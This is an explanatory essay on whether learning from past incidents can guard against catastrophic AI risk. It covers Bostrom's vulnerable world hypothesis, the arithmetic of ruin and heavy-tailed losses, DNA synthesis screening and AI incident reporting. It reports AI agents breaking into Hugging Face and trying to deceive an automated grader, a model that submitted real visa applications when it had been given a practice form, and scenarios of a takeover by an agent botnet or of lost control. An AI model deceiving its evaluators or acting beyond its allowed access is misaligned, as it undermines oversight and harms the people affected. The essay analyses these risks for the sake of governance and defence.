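The Halifax explosion flattened part of the city, but Boston was untouched and sent a relief train the same night. NotPetya wiped out almost every copy of the records that the shipping company Maersk needed to run its network. Maersk rebuilt the network from a copy in Ghana that survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984 and injured nearly 200,000. Even so, nearly everyone in India was unharmed, and governments and companies elsewhere could study the accident.

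### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's existence, Nick Bostrom listed car accidents, Bhopal and the world wars among the disasters people had learned from by trial and error. None of them had threatened humanity as a whole. He argued that trial and error can't work against a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because humanity would have no later chance to apply the lesson.

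In his 2019 paper, the source of the "easy nukes" story, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

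The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly all serious crimes in advance.
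- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require every country to cooperate.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The survivors could still learn from such a disaster, so his 2019 hypothesis covers more than the final errors he wrote about in 2002. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know when a danger is bad enough to justify drastic measures.

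Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also allows that a period of vulnerability can end, for example when someone invents an affordable defence.

Morone and Woodhouse studied what governments do when waiting for errors is too dangerous. They thought trial and error was poorly suited to environmental dangers, because one mistake might affect the whole planet or do permanent damage. Mistakes could also take a long time to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

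Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that American regulators had done their job badly, but found a "surprisingly intelligent process". Regulators tried to limit the damage from accidents they couldn't foresee, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested substances instead of waiting for people to fall ill. Morone and Woodhouse couldn't rule out luck, or cancers that had yet to appear. Still, their cases show that people can learn a good deal about a danger before the worst happens.

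### Surviving a thousand incidents

Suppose that each incident involving some technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of being ruinous, and that incidents are independent. If *p* is the chance of ruin per incident and *n* is the number of incidents, then

chance of survival = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If society has an independent one in 1,000 chance of not surviving each incident, its chance of surviving a single incident is 99.9 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000, society would need to cut the risk per incident to about one in 9,500.

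This calculation assumes that nobody learns anything. Wildavsky would object to that, and learning makes an enormous difference.

| Chance that an incident is ruinous | Chance of surviving 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% |
| Starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its value after each incident | 90% |
| Starts at 0.1% and grows by a thousandth of its value after each incident | 18% |
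| Stays at 0.001% | 99% |

In the second row, society would still have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million incidents, because the danger from each incident falls faster than the incidents accumulate. This is the best argument for trial and error even when ruin is possible, but it holds only if the lessons of small incidents also make ruinous ones less likely. The third row is closer to what pessimists about AI expect, which is that each incident will involve a slightly more capable system than the one before.

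### When past losses are a poor guide

Wildavsky also argued from the historical record that, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, partly because government monitoring of public health helped produce the improvement. The argument also depends on past losses being a good guide to future ones.

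Whether the worst single incident is survivable depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size increases. For one kind of incident, the chance of losing more than *x* million dollars might be 10^(−*x*/10), so every additional $10 million makes a loss ten times rarer. For another kind, the chance might be 1/*x* for any loss above $1 million, so a loss has to be ten times as large to be ten times rarer. Statisticians say the second kind has a *heavy tail*.

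| Loss greater than | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| $30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | Effectively never | 1 in 10,000 |

With the thin tail, losses average about $4.3 million, and the average of 1,000 recorded incidents will be close to that figure. The heavy tail has no true average for a record to approach. Suppose the first 1,000 incidents average $8 million each. There is about a one in ten chance that the next 1,000 will include a loss of more than $10 billion, which would exceed all the earlier losses combined and bankrupt anyone who had set aside $8 million per incident.

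Real losses have a ceiling, since even an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. The average loss is therefore finite, but it depends on the ceiling, which may not be clear from the record. In this example, the average is about $10 million if no incident can cost more than $10 billion, and about $15 million if the ceiling is $1 trillion. Nine times out of ten, a record of 1,000 incidents would contain nothing to distinguish these two ceilings.

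Deaths from epidemics seem to follow this pattern. In 2020 the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined major epidemics of the past 2,500 years and found that the death tolls had a tail at least as heavy as the one in the table. Nobody knows whether losses from AI have such a tail, because the record is too short.

A record of past accidents can also leave out the worst one. In 1975 a typhoon burst the Banqiao dam and many others in central China. By the official count about 26,000 people drowned, and some estimates that include later hunger and disease are several times higher. The Chinese government kept the details secret for years, and in 1988 Morone and Woodhouse still called Bhopal the worst civilian technological disaster in history.

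### How AI might remove the limit

Natural diseases have come closer to Bostrom's threshold than any invention has. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe. Because disease spreads by itself, even a small group might cause a pandemic if it could engineer and release the right pathogen.

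The evidence for AI's part in this is much weaker. AI gave beginners little measurable help in the 2025 laboratory trial, and Anthropic placed even Mythos 5 below its CB-2 threshold, though less confidently than it had placed earlier models. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can help someone create a disease that is worse than natural ones.

*Simultaneous failure of infrastructure.* Wildavsky's warning about backups applies to infrastructure because power stations, banks and hospitals increasingly rely on the same software and networks. *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) argues that a certain kind of complexity can cause collapse even if nobody invents anything like a black ball. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Most affected organisations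 recovered within days, but they did not face an attacker trying to prevent their recovery.

In his September 2026 essay, quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He was imagining agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He put the damage at potentially "hundreds of billions of dollars" and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. This is a forecast, not an estimate from past losses.

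But experts say such a takeover might not be feasible, Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. According to Rai, Demis Hassabis said in October that current systems couldn't yet do as much damage as might become possible in the coming years.

Even if Amodei is right, the first such botnet would be survivable. A loss of $500 billion would be about 50 times NotPetya's, but less than half a per cent of the world's annual output of more than $110 trillion. Halving output for a decade would cost roughly a thousand times as much. The $500 billion figure may understate the harm, however, if hospitals and water systems stopped working for weeks. Restarting them could also be slow, because engineers restoring electricity need communications networks, which themselves need electricity.

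*Loss of control over AI* could do the most harm of these routes, and has the least evidence behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide one version of it into steps: a dangerous process starts, affects the real world and spreads widely; people fail to stop it; it becomes a catastrophe for civilisation; and humanity can't recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. An argument for extinction must also explain why nobody would survive anywhere, since people live all over the world in very different circumstances.

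The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the first two steps. It spread among agents, but not widely through the outside world, and people stopped it within days. The later steps remain hypothetical. If each of the six transitions in the scheme had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 1.6 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, it would have a 26 per cent chance. People who agree about what happened at Hugging Face can therefore still have very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

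Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a route without a sudden disaster, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose the ability to take them back. Trial and error might fail here because no single incident is bad enough to make anyone stop.

### Nuclear weapons had no limit either

If AI's worst case is unsurvivable, the same was already true of nuclear and biological weapons. Governments had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and some states developed biological weapons. Society has survived both so far, so critics can reasonably ask why AI deserves special alarm.

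But governments tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, instead of letting them spread and learning from the results. They also learned from near misses. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, the nuclear precedent is a reason to rely on prevention rather than adaptation.

The nuclear record is also less comforting than it looks, because by the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war between great powers are compatible with an underlying risk of nearly 4 per cent a year. Katzman (1988), in a sympathetic review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, conceded that pessimists could say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons and genetically engineered microbes. He replied that technologically advanced societies had undeniably abolished plague and famine. Both points are true,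 but the end of plague and famine doesn't make nuclear weapons or engineered microbes any less dangerous.

### Guessed probabilities

The 0.1 per cent in the calculation of ruin is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Replacing it with 0.001 per cent raises the chance of survival from 37 to 99 per cent, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on this figure.

Surveys don't solve this. Rai describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if practical safeguards were in place. But the study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, and the United States recovered. The 12 per cent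 is therefore not an estimate of the chance of ruin, and a survey that did ask about ruin would still be a collection of judgements.

Wildavsky also objected when people assess a risk and then add a margin "to be conservative". He argued that a proper assessment already accounts for how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, so the extra margin counts the severity twice. He is right if the assessment includes everything that ruin would destroy. An assessment based on average past losses leaves that out, so some extra caution is justified.

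### The price of precaution

Precaution can also kill people. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year through better medicine. If a government delayed it for five years, five million people would die who could have been saved. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster on Bostrom's scale by more than about 0.4 percentage points, but the government would have to guess whether it did. Wildavsky added that resources spent on preventing imagined dangers aren't available for responding to real ones, and that central control makes everyone likely to be wrong in the same way.

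Bostrom's general remedy is much more drastic than a delay. He thinks civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, to be able to survive any invention that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. In some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. He also suggests narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

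Critics sometimes read Bostrom as demanding total surveillance now. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that Bostrom calls it necessary only if a black ball of this kind exists. He thinks the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. The correction is fair, but it means that how much freedom people gave up would depend on a guessed probability.

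In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes. He also warns against relying too heavily on governance, particularly when extreme scenarios are the reason for it. His second point is stronger, because a worldwide surveillance state could itself make an irreversible error. If such a state had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, its chance of avoiding that for 1,000 years would be only 37 per cent. Hanson's doubt about the trend is less reassuring, since a single black ball would be enough to destroy civilisation.

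Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. A scientist himself, he had implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, but Bostrom's argument has made him doubt that open, aggressive basic research can be the right policy forever.

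One of his examples shows why the absence of a known black ball isn't strong evidence that none exists. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, covered in magnesium sand whose grains have a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to light the sand could set the planet on fire. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they were nearly able to do it. The example doesn't show that anything similar is possible on Earth.

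Nielsen also argues that such a disaster could be easy to cause even though it hasn't happened by chance. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones deliberately. But he points out that whether something is ruinous depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. A germ's ability to cause a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on people's immunity. People can therefore sometimes remove this kind of danger if they finish adapting before anyone makes the germ.

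He wants a policy that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he sketches a form of surveillance that would be "provably beneficial". He also thinks markets provide too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Among other things, he suggests taxing AI companies for the dangers they create, similar to a carbon tax. Officials could base the tax on measured harm for problems such as misinformation, but for a ruinous accident that hasn't happened, they would have to base it on the same guessed probabilities.

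## Which past lessons pass the tests

Governments have to choose precautions without knowing how likely a ruinous accident is. Most of the options were first tried on cars, explosives or computer networks. Eight come up often, and whether the precedent supports each one depends on the kind of danger. In the table, "fails" means only that the precedent doesn't support the measure.

| Lesson from earlier technologies | People misusing AI | Agents run by an identifiable firm | Highly capable systems that nobody controls |
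|---|---|---|---|
| Use several independent layers of defence | Holds | Holds if changed | Fails |
| Control physical inputs | Holds if changed | Holds if changed | Holds if changed |
| Require incident reports and independent investigation | Holds if changed | Holds if changed | Fails |
| Make manufacturers responsible for safe design | Holds if changed | Holds if changed | Fails |
| Reward people who find flaws, and repair the flaws quickly | Holds if changed | Holds if changed | Fails |
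| Prepare to recover | Holds | Holds | Holds if changed |
| Deter criminals | Holds | Holds if changed | Fails |
| Wait for harm before regulating | Holds if changed | Holds if changed | Fails |

The third column is the least certain, because nobody has publicly identified such a system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belong in the second column, because OpenAI ran them and could switch them off.

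### Why a lesson can hold for people and fail for machines

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails is still a person with limited time and money who wants to avoid prison. The chatbot makes him faster and more skilled but has no plans of its own, so measures that worked on criminals before AI mostly still work on him.

The law can control an agent through the company that runs it. The company fears punishment even if the agent does not, and it has records and an off switch. Most of the changes needed in the second column would strengthen this control, for example by requiring the company to keep its records.

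If nobody controls a highly capable AI system, there is no owner to fine and there may be no records to examine. The system may look for a way round each new defence, and defenders who rely on similar AI can't be sure their own tools will work as intended. The measures most likely to keep working are those that don't need anyone to control the system. For example, a company that makes DNA can refuse an order whoever sends it, and a hospital can restore its files from a disk that was never connected to a network.

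### Six of the eight lessons

Layered defences work because an attacker has to get past every layer. If three layers each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But if a shared fault disables all three layers in one attack out of 20, about one in 20 succeeds, and adding the second and third layers has only halved the attacker's chance of success from one in ten.

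AI agents are most likely to break the condition that a technology does what its user wants. Copies of one model may fail together, so a company's layers of protection should include people, different models and ordinary limits on access. A highly capable system could study all the layers and plan a way past them. The layers might still slow it down, but multiplying their failure rates would make them look safer than they are.

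Criminal deterrence depends on having someone to punish. The law already covers the crimes people commit with AI, such as fraud and hacking, though AI may make the culprits harder to identify. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan warns that a group could attack one country and make the attack look like it came from another. He suggests an emergency line between Washington and Beijing to clear up such confusion. When a firm's AI agent does something nobody ordered, lawmakers have to rely on duties that the firm can breach without intending harm.

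Making manufacturers responsible for safe design worked for cars because fitting a better part to every new car was easier than changing the habits of millions of drivers. For AI, the condition most at risk is that the developer can correct or withdraw the product. Developers lose that ability when they release a model's weights, and they also lose the ability to detect misuse, as Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. They would therefore have to meet their safety duties before release. Firms that run agents would need enough money or insurance to pay for any harm the agents cause. These duties could make a loss of control less likely, but they would not help once control was lost.

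Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report software flaws, help when the reports arrive before criminals exploit the flaws and one repair protects everybody. They rely on defence getting cheaper as fast as attack does. Because AI has cut the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of repairing them, more of the money should go to repairs, especially in hospitals and schools. Companies could also pay outsiders who find ways to make AI agents misbehave, although retraining an agent is a less certain remedy than fixing a line of code. A highly capable system might find new flaws faster than people could install the repairs.

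Preparing for recovery helps whatever caused the damage. For cyberattacks, Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation, spare capacity in critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair. In an extreme case of AI-generated deception, they think a country might have to rerun an election. These measures only help if the worst incident is survivable. Maersk had an offline backup by luck, but organisations facing a hostile AI system would need to keep backups offline deliberately, because the system could attack the recovery too.

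Waiting for harm before regulating shows legislators which rules they need and avoids useless ones, but it works only if society has time to respond and can bear the losses. Waiting is still reasonable for a new kind of online fraud that does small, visible damage, but not for biological weapons. Governments could act on near misses involving AI agents run by firms instead of waiting for a disaster. If nobody controls an AI system, the first serious harm could come too late to be a useful warning.

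### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in the same Brookings collection, notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes nuclear plants easier to monitor. But almost anyone who wants to engineer a dangerous virus needs synthetic DNA, and most people have to buy it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. The materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and less than $1,000 today, so price no longer offers much protection.

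A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is, then fills, delays or refuses the order. The check is the same whether a student, a terrorist or an AI agent places the order, and whether a person or a model designed the sequence.

But the design itself can matter. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that these proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

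Two estimates of how widely suppliers screen orders seem to conflict. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that only 20 per cent of orders go unscreened. These could both be right if large suppliers screen and handle most orders, or if many suppliers screen without saying so, but an attacker still needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

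Suppliers that do screen also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. According to IFP, experts argued about the study's methods, but unpublished tests supported its general conclusion that screening is inadequate.

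Supporters of screening disagree about how much a gap matters. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP thinks this argument overlooks deterrence. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it.

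A simple calculation shows when IFP is right. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and they recognise 90 per cent of dangerous orders. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, there is a 72 per cent chance that the supplier recognises the order. If only 20 per cent of suppliers screen, the chance is 18 per cent. But if attackers can find out which suppliers don't screen, it falls to zero in both cases. In IFP's own model, which also includes deterrence and repeated attempts, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefits rise quickly only above 50 to 60 per cent.

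The United States adopted stricter rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The machines must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

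Full enforcement starts in October 2027, which is 21 years after a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper vetting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* cites that sale as evidence that existing safeguards were too weak.

Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. The policy might even help attackers a little, because a public list telling researchers which suppliers have certificates would also show which lack them. IFP prefers a rule for every supplier in a country, because an attacker would then have to assume that any of them might screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research. FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026) calls for compulsory screening, and its signatories include the heads of OpenAI,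 Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA.

Other gaps are technical. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who is concerned that attackers could avoid the 50-nucleotide limit by ordering shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules don't cover machines already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back old machines.

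The bottleneck may be weakening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They also think AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being effective. This resembles Toner's analogy of shrinking uranium, although DNA controls are still some way from being useless.

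The lesson therefore holds only if screening covers all customers and shorter sequences, and spreads to more countries. The European Union has proposed binding rules, while Britain's guidance is voluntary. China has about a third of the world's synthetic DNA suppliers, and ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda for American talks with Beijing. India has the third-largest number of suppliers, but *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) reports that it has no dedicated rules for selling synthetic DNA.

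Screening orders could stop even a highly capable system that nobody controls, as long as the system needed outside suppliers. It would be less effective against a system that could persuade a respectable laboratory to place the order. Hacking needs no special materials, so it has no equivalent safeguard.

### Investigating AI accidents as aviation does

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and testimony, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records. The board doesn't regulate airlines, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to fear its findings. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, but the full investigation often takes more than a year.

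Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face break-in did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They propose legal protection for some confidential information and clear triggers for opening an investigation.

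The condition most likely to fail is that people learn from incidents before the technology changes, so early reports of near misses are especially useful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself.

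The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training.

State laws go further. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of these duties start on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest must also pay for an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. EIN Presswire's *New Law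 Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Many near misses may still go unreported. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* gives two examples of a critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer outside a controlled test in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The visa applications seem to fit neither. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because the agents tried to deceive an automated grader during what OpenAI had meant to be a controlled test.

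New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports but not audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April guide, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The EU AI Act covers more models because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. But EU rules don't require the independent investigations that GovAI recommends.

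Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit outside evaluators, who could notice problems that a visiting team would miss, but each company still decides what its evaluators see and publish. Six companies, including these two, signed a White House accord on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

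An auditor checks each year whether a company follows its own safety rules, while an investigator finds out why something went wrong, even if the company followed all of them. For example, sound written rules might not have prevented the configuration error behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

Senator Ed Markey has proposed a board closer to the aviation model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, his bill would create a five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings. People could report near misses anonymously. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies now mostly investigate their own incidents, despite the conflict of interest. The board would cover only cybersecurity, so another body would have to investigate a biological accident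 involving AI.

The aviation lesson holds for firms' agents if the law makes companies keep records, lets investigators demand them and covers near misses. Investigators should publish early findings within weeks, because a full report that takes 18 months might describe an obsolete model. They could also use company records to reconstruct much of what a criminal did with a hosted model, but probably not what someone did with an open-weight model at home. A system that nobody controls may leave no reliable records, and there would be no company to demand them from.

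### Why governments underinvest in resilience

Several of these lessons depend on public money, which has been slow to arrive. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, though they point out that both sides of the dispute over AI support these measures.

They think restrictions on AI companies are more tempting than resilience because the president can impose some of them alone, and because it feels fair to burden the companies that create the risk. The president cannot build resilience alone, and politicians get little credit for an attack that never happens. Researchers have a similar bias. Bernardi and colleagues observe that research on the risks of the most advanced AI mostly focuses on changing the models or restricting access to them. By contrast, an estimate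 they cite puts adaptation at 27 per cent of climate spending.

DNA suppliers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that screens pays the whole cost, but everyone benefits if screening prevents a pandemic. IFP cites a British analysis that estimated a benefit to society of £3.50 for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. The estimate depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows, but screening costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if the estimate were much too optimistic.

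With the November policy, the federal government acted on one of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals, but the policy may lack the money to work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to set the standards and test the screening programs, and NTI notes that these duties depend on available funding. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none working full-time on the benchtop machines.
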